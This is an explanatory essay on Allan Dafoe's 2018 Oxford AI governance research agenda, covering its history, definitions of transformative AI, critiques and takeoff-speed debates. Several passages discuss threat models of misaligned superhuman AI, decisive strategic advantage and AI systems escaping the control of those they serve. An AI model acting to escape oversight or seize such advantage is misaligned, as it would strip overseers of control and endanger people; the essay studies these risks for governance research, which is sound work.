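# The 2018 Oxford Research Agenda for AI Governance: Technical Landscape, AI Politics and Ideal Governance

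## How the agenda came to be written, 2014 to 2018

AI governance is the study of how humanity can best manage the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. People also use the term more broadly for the norms, laws and institutions that shape how companies and governments build and use AI. *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, came out of a University of Oxford group now known as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Dafoe finished a first draft in July 2017 and dated version 1.0 to 27 August 2018. The 53-page agenda consists largely of questions for the young field to research, about how quickly AI might improve, what states and firms would do with it, and what institutions people would build if they could agree.

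### The institute and the book

GovAI began inside the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history of the institute. FHI brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to work on large questions about the future, and its first major project concerned the ethics of human enhancement. AI became the main focus later, partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller.

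Dafoe uses "superintelligence" to mean AI "vastly better than humans at all important tasks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding and vaguer idea: a system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can, whereas most AI does one kind. Dafoe mostly avoids the term AGI and writes of "advanced AI", meaning systems much more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, whether or not they are general.

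For background he sends readers to four chapters of Bostrom's book. In "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion" Bostrom asks how fast a machine might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and sets up a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. People supply the effort at first. Once the system supplies most of it, in proportion to its own intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant and faster if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom thought an explosive takeoff was more likely than a slow one. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, though, so the formula is useful for laying out the argument but not for showing whether he was right.

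Takeoff speed matters for the next chapter on Dafoe's list, "Decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to let one project dominate the world. A rival six months behind could still compete if the takeoff lasts ten years, but not if it lasts a week. "Multipolar scenarios" covers the case where no project gains such a lead and many powerful systems coexist. Machine workers that cost almost nothing to copy would then push wages below what a human being needs to live on, and competition would favour whatever is efficient, whether or not anyone values it. In "The strategic picture", Bostrom argues for speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones, and for collaboration between projects, since projects in a close race have reason to skimp on safety.

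These are political questions, and Bostrom had treated them as a philosopher, by deducing what his assumptions implied. Nobody had yet done much to check his conclusions against the history of arms control or industrial policy.

### A scholar of war takes up AI

Dafoe was at Yale, studying why great powers fight. He said in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world for the possibility* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that AI had interested him since he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as an undergraduate. Kurzweil's chart projected the growth of computing power and marked where it would pass the brain of a mouse, of a person and of all people together. Dafoe found the trend compelling, although he thought the comparison with brains was "hugely problematic".

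Dafoe started a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell, where he found the department more interested in how societies construct technology than in how technology was changing them. He wrote his master's thesis on technological determinism, and one of its cases was Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers tried to isolate the country until an American fleet arrived. He concluded that military and economic competition limits how far any society can choose its own path. He returned to this idea in the agenda, where he lists the slow erosion of values under competition as one of the catastrophic risks.

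After that Dafoe moved to political science and the study of war. For years he told friends not to worry about AI yet, because machines could not beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Dafoe had meant to take up AI once he had tenure, but he wrote to Bostrom instead of waiting.

A talk Dafoe gave at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017 makes it clearer how the study of war leads to AI. Effective altruism is a research field and a community of people who try to find the best ways of doing good and act on them. Most wars are small, he said, but a very few enormous ones cause most of the deaths, so someone who wants to reduce the harm of war should study those, however rare. If one extrapolates the distribution, most of the expected harm lies in wars that have never happened and would kill a billion people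 or more. The stakes are higher still if one counts future generations. If a billion people were alive on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there would be some 10,000 trillion lives in total, and lowering the chance of extinction by one ten-trillionth would save a thousand lives in expectation.

Dafoe warned his audience not to take the numbers too seriously. They also cannot show that AI in particular deserves the effort, because advocates of almost any cause could claim an effect that small. To make that case, he relied on other evidence, including a survey he had worked on in which AI researchers gave a median 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction.

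### Three groups and their dates

GovAI gives 2018 as its founding year and names two predecessors: the Global Politics of AI Research Group, founded at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, founded at Oxford in 2017.

Some of the work at Yale took place in the classroom. In *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), a Yale student thanks Dafoe for a seminar called "Global Politics of AI", and also thanks Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung, Matthijs Maas, Baobao Zhang and Remco Zwetsloot. Dafoe thanks all five in the agenda.

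The programme also had a forerunner at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, recommended a $1.5 million grant to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre, according to its page on the *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence*. Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, dates the centre to 2015, while Sandberg dates it to 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* listed "AI strategy" as one of four research areas, alongside AI safety, biological risk and the study of what matters most for the long-run future. At the end of that year, the institute announced the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors.

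The name changed gradually from "Program" to "Centre." Wiblin and Harris called Dafoe director of the Center in May 2018, but Creighton still used "Program" three days after version 1.0 of the agenda. Dafoe used both names in the agenda itself, with "Centre" on the title page and "Program" in the first footnote.

Sandberg records that the foundation Open Philanthropy granted the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. GovAI had seven core researchers by 2019 and left the university in 2021. The institute closed in April 2024 after years of conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Ough gives an outsider's account of this in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

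### The problem of ill-defined questions

Dafoe saw that leaders of governments and firms wanted advice on AI, while scholars were paying the subject almost no attention. To show what was at stake, he asks readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that one big push of 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. He then asks what advice the laboratory or its government should be given. For Dafoe, the AI governance problem is how to be ready for that situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

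The people closest to the subject thought they were not ready even to do the research. Carrick Flynn had come to the institute on a three-week contract as an office manager and was running its AI strategy programme by September 2017. That month he argued in a post, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017), that tangled and poorly defined questions were holding the whole field back. He said the field most needed "disentanglement research", which he called a "squishy made-up term" and used to mean work in an area so new that the concepts, questions and methods are themselves unclear. Bostrom was his model of someone good at it.

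In Flynn's view, someone first had to break a large question into smaller ones that ordinary specialists could study. People in government and industry could do little until the specialists' findings showed which direction to push in. Until then, he thought it wiser to hold off on most policy. He did not know, for example, whether a country should have a national AI laboratory or whether developers should face strict liability for accidents, and he feared that a wrong first step would be hard to reverse. He counted three or perhaps four recommendations that seemed robust, including funding safety research and avoiding arms races.

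Ben Garfinkel, another researcher in the group, gave Flynn an example of a tangled question: how might AI plausibly develop, and how do the policy implications of each possibility differ? Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had each described a different future and struggled even to explain to one another what they meant. Garfinkel thought a good taxonomy of scenarios would at least let people say that a policy would help in one scenario and not in another.

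Some of Flynn's reviewers doubted that disentangling was so central, since there might already be plenty of concrete questions to answer. A reader who commented under the post thought the advice to wait was risky, because China had just published a national AI strategy, Washington think tanks were hiring, and whoever spoke early would gain influence that latecomers could not easily win back. That seems the stronger objection, because it holds even if Flynn was right about how confused the field was. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", so it is better evidence of the programme manager's views in 2017 than of his views today.

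Dafoe agreed with Wiblin that disentangling looked like the highest priority, but said that it was hard to do at scale and that there were now enough tractable questions for "normal science" to begin. Historians could study past attempts to control dangerous technology, economists could model races, and others could run opinion surveys. The agenda was meant to make this work possible. In August 2018, Leung told Creighton that much of the group's work was still about framing the issues and that it did not yet have sufficiently robust policy recommendations for the near term.

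### Safety and governance

Dafoe distinguishes AI governance from the older field of AI safety. In his account, AI safety deals with the technical questions of how to build AI, while AI governance deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. AI governance also tries to ensure that those people have the incentives, time, training and support to do so for everyone's benefit.

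In Boston, Dafoe had given a reason why the first might depend on the second. He conjectured that checking whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended is not very hard if they have enough time with the finished system, and nearly impossible if they don't. Much would then depend on whether competition leaves them that time. Even if the conjecture is wrong, a safety technique helps only if developers use it, and Sandberg gives much the same reason for the institute's move into governance.

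AI governance overlaps with AI safety, which is itself a topic of the agenda and takes up about nine pages, more than any other topic. Anyone designing an agreement between rival laboratories has to know what the laboratories would have to give up for safety and whether an outsider could verify it, and they depend on engineers to answer both questions.

### From draft to version 1.0

Dafoe changed the plan as he worked on it. The draft that Flynn quoted in September 2017 divided "AI strategy" into four clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics, AI governance and AI policy, the last for drafting actual policies. By December, when Dafoe presented an outline to machine-learning researchers in *Governing the AI Revolution*, he had dropped the policy cluster. His slides used "AI governance" both for the whole problem and for one of the three remaining clusters. Version 1.0 removed this ambiguity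 by renaming the cluster "AI ideal governance". Dropping the policy cluster fits Flynn's belief that concrete policy would have to wait, although Dafoe may have had other reasons.

For a while the document also had another name. Dafoe gave a talk at Stanford in January 2018 subtitled "The Research Landscape", and Zwetsloot (2018) cited the text in a reading list that July as a forthcoming "AI Governance Research Landscape". Sandberg dates its publication to 2017, the year of the first draft.

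Dafoe wrote most of the text and thanks 39 people by name, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. Those he especially thanks include Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest funder. The agenda therefore reflects the thinking of a community that had already largely agreed on what mattered, more than the thinking of Dafoe alone.

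The finished version has nine numbered topics in three clusters, and an appendix on what makes a good forecasting question.

| Cluster | Topics | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | 1. Mapping technical possibilities; 2. Assessing AI progress; 3. AI safety | 19 pages |
| AI politics | 4. Domestic and mass politics; 5. International political economy; 6. International security | 14 pages |
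| AI ideal governance | 7. Values and principles; 8. Institutions and mechanisms; 9. Positive visions | 4 pages |

"Positive visions" was missing from the December outline, and its whole cluster is still little more than a sketch.

Dafoe opens the agenda with six disclaimers. They include warnings that the document is long and dense, and that it is too much of a "firehose" to be concise but too sketchy to be comprehensive. He also says that reading it is not enough to get a newcomer up to speed, which may take several months, and that it is not authoritative, because it covers topics outside his expertise. He invites specialists to write short reviews of the topics he has neglected.

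The other two had more effect on what the agenda could do. One is its focus on extreme risks. Dafoe chose these over moderate risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme stakes, many of them effective altruists. The preface contains little to persuade readers who do not share that priority. Dafoe does not claim that extreme risks are probable, or even that they are the most important ones.

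The remaining disclaimer is that the agenda has no single focus. Dafoe was willing to tell any one person what to work on, but he thought the range of useful work for researchers as a group was vast and that people should follow their own skills and interests. "Landscape" was perhaps a more accurate title than "agenda", because the document sets out the questions without specifying which to answer first.

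## Setting the scope: transformative AI, extreme risks and three clusters

### How large a change counts

AI affects so many things that Dafoe limits the field's scope to transformative AI, which he defines as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Some people reserve the word "transformative" for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which he calls revolutionary impacts, while others use it for the mundane reorganisation of an industry. Dafoe explains in a footnote that he means a magnitude between the two.

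Most people who study AI's impact work on its less dramatic effects, and the wider definition let the field learn from their research. It also kept researchers alert to major changes that start small. Few people who saw the first domesticated plants or the first steam engines would have thought them revolutionary. Even inventors can misjudge their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and two years later they had built an aeroplane. Dafoe admits that the wider definition may cause researchers to lose sight of the largest impacts and spread their efforts too thin.

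Karnofsky had set a higher bar two years earlier, when Open Philanthropy was preparing to make AI risk a priority. For Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, transformative AI brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which an AI technology can meet in any of these ways:

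- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

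The date in the jobs criterion matters because people move into new occupations as machines take over the old ones. Without it, AI might never be able to do half of the jobs that exist at a given time, however much work it did. Karnofsky also left room for systems that lack most human abilities but are very good in a few important areas. This affected his forecast of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which he based partly on the many routes he saw to it.

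An AI system that could find every missile submarine at sea would threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That change in power is radical enough to meet Dafoe's definition of transformative AI, since he lists the security of nuclear retaliation among the things AI might alter. It would meet Karnofsky's definition only if the resulting upheaval changed civilisation as much as farming or factories did. Software that takes over an insurer's claims department meets neither definition, but a system that can independently do the research behind an invention as important as the steam engine meets both.

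The word "could" makes Dafoe's definition easy to stretch. For example, he writes at the start of the agenda that AI experts see roughly a 10 per cent chance within a decade, and 25 per cent within two, of capabilities that could radically transform welfare, wealth or power. He explains in a footnote that the experts had in fact given dates for AI that is better than all humans at all tasks. If AI can be transformative well below that level, the chance of transformative AI should be higher than the figures he quotes.

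In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) find these definitions vague. They ask what Dafoe would count as a "radical" change and what Karnofsky means by "comparable to the industrial revolution". From the history of technology they draw a common core, which they call practically irreversible change. No group could undo such a change, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Doing away with electricity now, for instance, would probably kill a great many people. They then sort these changes by how much of life they affect and how extreme they are.

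| Level | What it takes | Historical comparison | Possible route for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons | Widespread AI surveillance; drone swarms |
| Transformative | Such change across most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Larger language models; systems that learn to make decisions from recorded data |
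| Radically transformative | Such change, and large enough to shift the main measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky's definition covers only the bottom row of the table. Dafoe's covers at least part of every row, because he names the nuclear revolution as a comparison. The levels make it easier to see when two people mean different things, but assigning a technology to a level still requires judgement. For example, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put AI surveillance in the top row but concede that it might belong lower down if it made authoritarian rule very hard to overthrow.

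They also leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems, reasoning that societies have made progress against such bias and can therefore reverse it. Whittlestone was less sure in a paper with Carina Prunkl, which asked whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. The answer determines whether such bias belongs in the field of transformative AI, but neither paper settles the question.

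Open Philanthropy evidently saw a risk of confusion too. In a later note on what it meant by "transformative AI", it stressed that it had an extremely large change in mind, and accepted that others could legitimately use the term for smaller changes.

### One laboratory and four catastrophes

Dafoe asks readers to imagine a laboratory whose researchers expect a breakthrough within 6 to 24 months. Even if they are not building a general intelligence, they might gain abilities such as lie detection, mapping and manipulating social networks, interpreting intercepted signals and satellite images, bargaining, and engineering. They do not know which ability will arrive first, whether several small advances will combine into a large one, or how hard it will be to make the result safe.

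The scenario implies that research must start early, because someone will need advice and it will be too late to begin once they ask. It also places the decisive moment inside one organisation, shortly before a breakthrough. This makes it little help in thinking about the many other high-stakes effects of advanced AI that would come about gradually, through the choices of thousands of firms and officials.

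From the laboratory Dafoe turns to four sources of catastrophic risk.

One extreme risk is **robust totalitarianism**. Lie detectors, ubiquitous sensors, people's digital traces and autonomous weapons could shift power from the public to elites, especially leaders. Democracies might slide into dictatorship, and dictatorships might become very hard to remove.

AI could lead to **great-power war, possibly nuclear**. If AI seemed likely to give a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, or to shift the balance of power, a state might start a preventive war. AI could also speed up a crisis beyond people's ability to manage it, leading to a war nobody intended.

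Superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values could cause human extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe thinks this is much more likely if laboratories or countries are racing, because safety work probably takes time and resources.

**Value erosion from competition** could happen even if humanity escaped the other three risks. Firms and states repeatedly have to choose between what they ultimately value and what keeps them competitive. Those that choose competitiveness gain wealth and power, and over time the world may lose things that almost everyone wanted to keep.

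Dafoe explains in the preface that he writes about risks more than benefits because people often have to anticipate risks earlier, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size.

He then argues that all four risks are negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A factory that pollutes a river doesn't bear the cost of the dead fish, so it pollutes more than it would if it did. A laboratory that takes a small chance of causing a global catastrophe is in a similar position, since it would keep most of the gains from success but bear only a small part of the harm from failure. The harms from AI may be enormous and hard to predict, and many of the people affected would have no vote because they live in other countries or have not yet been born.

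This argument is why Dafoe puts so much faith in institutions, the usual remedy for externalities. He considers the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks, and fears that without them only a technical miracle might be enough.

This framing fits some risks better than others. It fits erosion of values very well, because competitors could all be better off if they agreed on limits. It fits totalitarianism only loosely, because a company that develops a lie detector may harm strangers as a by-product, but a dictator who buys it harms them on purpose. The remedy for that is to take power from someone who wants to keep it. Good institutions are sufficient to deal with misaligned AI only if engineers can make advanced systems safe given enough time, or if the institutions are strong enough to stop anyone from building them.

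### The city and its planners

Dafoe explains the three clusters by comparing AI governance with building a new city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying materials, for example how the price and strength of steel are changing. Research on AI politics is like studying how developers, residents and businesses with different goals for the city might harm one another, and how they could cooperate instead. Research on ideal governance is like working out which infrastructure, laws and norms would make the best city, and proposing master plans that could persuade people to adopt a common vision.

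He expects people to have more to discuss with others in their own cluster but thinks most work will have to draw on the other clusters. The analogy makes the technical side look more independent than it is. The safety of AI systems depends partly on whether competition leaves rival laboratories time for safety research, while the strength of steel does not depend on how developers get along.

Dafoe gives two reasons to draw up long-term plans for a technology that does not yet exist. People can build good principles into institutions more easily while the stakes are low. Powerful governments and firms may also cooperate sooner if they can see that the plan is compatible with their interests.

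Dafoe changed the third cluster's question when he renamed it. At Stanford in January 2018, he still called it "AI governance" and asked what options for global governance were available, given what research in the other two clusters had shown, and what people should work towards. By August he was asking, "What would we cooperate to build if we could?" This temporarily sets aside the earlier question of which feasible option to choose, which may help people who disagree about the next step to find that they want the same thing in the end. But it leaves no obvious place for working out how to get from the ideal to a law or company rule that somebody could adopt next year.

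The policy cluster of the 2017 draft would have been that place. One trace of it remains in version 1.0, where Dafoe introduces the technical landscape as a foundation for the later study of politics, ideal governance "and policy", although the agenda has no part on policy. He brought the cluster back in 2019 in the slides for *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, where he lists policy as a fourth area and describes it as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions.

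Dafoe's slides fill another gap by listing privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability next to safety and alignment under "politics of algorithms". Version 1.0 has a whole topic on safety but no heading for any of the first four, although its part on surveillance comes close to privacy. The 2018 agenda therefore has no obvious place for the complaint of a job applicant rejected by a biased program, though that is a matter of AI governance in the ordinary sense of the term.

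### The present and the far future

Some critics thought that complaints like the applicant's should come first. John Zysman, a political scientist, and Mark Nitzberg, who runs an AI research centre at Berkeley, wrote that governing AI, "at least for now", meant managing the people who create and deploy it. In *Governing AI* (2020), they treat AI as one tool alongside big data and digital platforms. Regulating AI alone, they argue, would be like regulating steam engines when the first factories appeared.

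They would rather look at AI sector by sector, because a mistake in a shirt advertisement matters much less than a mistake in a diagnosis. One of their cases is Clearview AI, a company that had collected over three billion images of faces. More than 600 law-enforcement agencies had adopted its software with little or no scrutiny.

Part of their case rested on AI's limits in 2020. They described it as statistical inference that worked only in well-specified domains and lacked the common sense of a toddler or a house pet. General-purpose models have since made much of that description out of date, along with the argument that law-makers could safely leave general AI for later. The case for looking at data, platforms and particular sectors still stands, because it does not depend on AI staying narrow.

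Zysman and Nitzberg are also closer to Dafoe than they may seem. They share the agenda's view that governance should shape the incentives and circumstances of the people who build and use AI, but they disagree with Dafoe about which AI to govern and how soon to begin. Zysman and Nitzberg deliberately left out the dramatic risks, even though such risks were part of Nitzberg's job.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the way people were having this argument. Researchers had come to talk of a "near-term" camp, which worried about biased algorithms and self-driving cars, and a "long-term" camp, which worried about superintelligence. Prunkl, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Whittlestone, at Cambridge, thought the labels ran together several choices that researchers can make separately:

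- whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- whether to study immediate effects on society or effects far in the future;
- whether to prefer well-understood problems or uncertain ones;
- whether to study effects of every size or give priority to the extreme ones.

All of these are matters of degree. Separating them reveals a neglected area: the long-run effects of the AI that people already use, such as slow changes in what they regard as private. Prunkl and Whittlestone plotted capabilities on one axis and the time horizon of impacts on the other. They placed the AI Now Institute in New York in the corner for present systems and present effects. They judged that GovAI worked mostly on long-term impacts, but of systems ranging from current to very advanced ones. So even by 2020, the Oxford group's "long-term" work was not limited to superintelligence.

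Misunderstandings between the camps hindered their debate. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue against Bostrom that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk now, and that arguing about dates kept them from discussing this.

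Prunkl and Whittlestone praise the agenda's preface as a good example of stating assumptions openly, but they wanted more of the reasoning behind the focus on extreme risks. That criticism is fair, since Dafoe's main reason for prioritizing extreme risks over moderate ones is that his readers already do. Even with clearer labels, however, a researcher with one year may have to choose between a problem that is certain and one that might be vast. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that this tension may be a central cause of the divide.

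Another way to soften the divide is to trace one kind of harm from its present form to its extreme. Whittlestone and Clarke do this for five kinds in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022). For attacks and accidents, they start with researchers who slightly altered an image of a stop sign so that a model misclassified it as a yield sign, and end with a society that relies on AI for several critical systems, which might all fail together. For power, they start with an Amazon program that marked down women's job applications and end with the possibility that AI will concentrate power more than ever before. This approach makes the agenda's four catastrophes look less remote, but it works less well for risks that have no mild version.

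### AI as normal technology

The best-known recent challenge to Dafoe's frame concerns the point at which AI does good or harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025 and restated it that September. They compare AI with electricity, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that many steps lie between building a more capable model and changing society. Companies have to turn the model into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

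Each step has its own speed limit, which a more capable model does not remove. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous costs of not modernising. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if AI advances quickly and begins to improve itself, and they would focus more on how people deploy AI than on how fast laboratories develop it.

This bears on the word "could" in the definitions of transformative AI. A system that could do most of the jobs of 2016 would meet Karnofsky's detailed definition as soon as it was ready, even if no employer ever bought it. Karnofsky knew that a system could meet this definition without meeting his other one, but thought this unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long gap between the two definitions being met.

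The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, replied to the original essay that the main point at issue is whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this matters little, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, another forum post, objects that "normal" is the wrong word for a view on which AI could substitute for people in much of what they do within a few decades.

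The argument about slow adoption is strong where millions of people have to change how they work. It is weaker for the agenda's laboratory, which could use a new system itself, for example to do AI research, without waiting for customers. A government that wants to watch its citizens or find enemy submarines also has a motive and a budget for fast adoption that most employers lack. On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can keep AI systems under control without first aligning them or making a scientific breakthrough. They note that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject this one.

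Dafoe calls AI a general purpose technology in the first sentence of the agenda's abstract. Narayanan and Kapoor also start from this view, asking people to treat AI like other powerful general purpose technologies, but they differ from Dafoe over how much attention the extreme cases deserve.

### How Dafoe widened the frame

By September 2020, Dafoe was paying more attention to ordinary cases. In an essay on the opportunity in AI governance, he distinguishes three perspectives on what advanced AI might be like.

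In Bostrom's superintelligence perspective, one or a few artificial agents are far more capable than any human. In the ecology perspective, there is a varied population of systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies. Dafoe's examples are Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, in which machine minds displace people from the economy without a single moment of takeover, and Eric Drexler's idea of many superhuman but narrow services. In the general purpose technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or computers, and even mundane versions could increase inequality, make repression easier and unsettle nuclear deterrence. Dafoe thought most economists and policy analysts came closest to this last view.

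Dafoe thought superintelligence was sufficient but not necessary to create an existential risk. Better sensors could expose a country's nuclear weapons to a first strike, and social media could weaken democracies until they could no longer make sound decisions about AI. He compared such indirect causes to smoking, since a policy that gets people to quit may prevent more cancer deaths than investment in chemotherapy. The ecology and general purpose perspectives also make it easier to see structural risk, which is the risk of harm that no single accident or misuse explains.

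Someone who expects superintelligence soon, through rapid self-improvement, should concentrate funding on the few groups most likely to build it and on their safety work. Someone who takes the general purpose view should spread funding across economics, security studies and many kinds of policy. Dafoe was unsure which view was right and wanted a mixture. He hoped the field would become a "Metropolis" with close links to computer science, social science and government, rather than an "Island". But he recognized that choosing between areas becomes harder once researchers take almost every area of social science seriously, and he had already declined to choose for them in the agenda.

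In his opening chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022), Dafoe replaces the perspectives, which were guesses about what form AI would take, with three theoretical lenses. Each lens places AI in a class with older examples, so that researchers can use history as evidence.

AI is a general purpose technology, so it should raise growth and disrupt whatever depends on the old ways of doing things. People who expect to lose from it may resist it, and states will compete over it because military power depends on such technologies.

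AI is an information technology, so it is expensive to create and cheap to copy, which favours a few large firms and a few star workers. Low copying costs can also make consumption more equal, because someone on a median wage can afford most of the films, games and navigation apps that a billionaire uses. Information technology also changes who can control whom. The telegraph took away much of ambassadors' independence, and autonomous weapons could let a commander have an order carried out without relying on officers who might refuse it.

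The intelligence lens is the most unusual and, by Dafoe's account, the least developed. He counts the abacus, markets, bureaucracies and a monarch's chief adviser as intelligence technologies because they all help someone solve problems. The more capable ones can escape the control of the people they serve, as Enron's managers did when they misrepresented the company's finances. Dafoe suggests that readers who find runaway AI implausible start from this old political problem, which societies have only partly solved. He thought this lens probably covered AI's most important effects, and he wanted social scientists to join the computer scientists who were doing nearly all the work on alignment.

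In the same chapter, Dafoe makes the idea of externalities more practical by asking, for any new problem, whether an existing institution covers the right territory and subject, represents the people affected, and has the necessary expertise and enough influence to change behaviour. Traffic-safety agencies meet these criteria fairly well for self-driving cars, although they would need new ways to test software and to deal with the risk of someone hacking a whole fleet at once. No existing institution comes close to meeting them for rivalry between great powers, which he considers among the hardest things to govern.

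Dafoe also reworded the four risks. He grouped totalitarianism with inequality and social turbulence, which added polarisation and workers' declining share of income. Misaligned AI became "the problems of control, alignment, and political order". War and value erosion changed less. He quoted both his own definition of transformative AI and Karnofsky's without choosing between them. Citing Prunkl and Whittlestone, he wrote that it was often a mistake to set AI ethics against work on existential risk. He recommended "scalable governance", meaning solutions to pressing problems that will also help with extreme ones.

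## Mapping what AI could do and whom it would favour

The agenda's first topic is which powerful abilities AI might acquire, in what order, and whom each would help. Dafoe begins by asking whether AI will at some point improve suddenly at almost everything, because that could make most of this work pointless. The transformative abilities would then arrive at about the same time, and it would hardly matter whether anyone had predicted that hacking would come before persuasion.

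### Ways progress could be rapid and broad

Dafoe lists several mechanisms that could produce rapid progress across many tasks, and says that they partly overlap:

- Many tasks may depend on one shared ability. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, brought gains in image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing. A big advance in transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one task to another, might do the same more widely.
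- Someone may remove a bottleneck. A single large training dataset has sometimes been enough to make AI suddenly better at a task.
- There may be an overhang, meaning a stock of some input that nobody can fully use yet. Examples are computers that could run a better algorithm if one existed, and digitised science textbooks that no system can yet read.
- AI may speed up AI research, so that each generation helps people build the next one sooner.
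- Investment may surge.
- Training a system may cost far more than running it. The computers that trained one system could then run thousands of copies.

Dafoe explains in a footnote that bottlenecks and overhangs are closely related, and gives a simple formula:

progress = f(X, Y, Z) = MIN(X, Y, Z)

Suppose AI progress depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and is only as high as the lowest of the three. If algorithms are at 0 while data and computing power are at 1, progress is 0. Supplying the missing algorithm removes the bottleneck, and progress rises to 1. If only computing power is at 1, a better algorithm alone changes nothing, because data is still at 0. The computing power is then an overhang, which goes unused until both of the other inputs are available.

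The formula implies sudden progress only if the scarce input improves suddenly. If algorithms rise gradually from 0 to 1 over twenty years, so does progress. An overhang determines how much an improvement in the scarce input can raise overall progress.

### The dispute over sudden progress

Dafoe cites Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, for arguments that general progress will be rapid. He cites Hanson, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Ben Goertzel, and Katja Grace and her research project AI Impacts for the sceptical side. He adds that most mainstream views of AI are implicitly sceptical too.

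The sceptics mainly dispute that progress would be local. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces Hanson's description of the scenario Hanson doubts. In that scenario, a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big innovation in AI software, and the team and its system then race ahead. If all the leading companies instead advanced very quickly together, no single project would necessarily gain control of the world.

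AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a detailed case against jumps. It measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In 2007, for example, chess programs jumped ahead by a little over five years. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified only about five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. The paper then considers why AI might be an exception.

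One argument is that a developer could copy the first human-level system many times at almost no cost. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but it only replaces a slightly worse player on each. Copying can therefore only magnify a jump that something else has caused.

Another argument starts from the fact that humans came to achieve vastly more than other apes after a short period of evolution. But evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so a designer aiming for those skills might have got useful results from a much smaller brain. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

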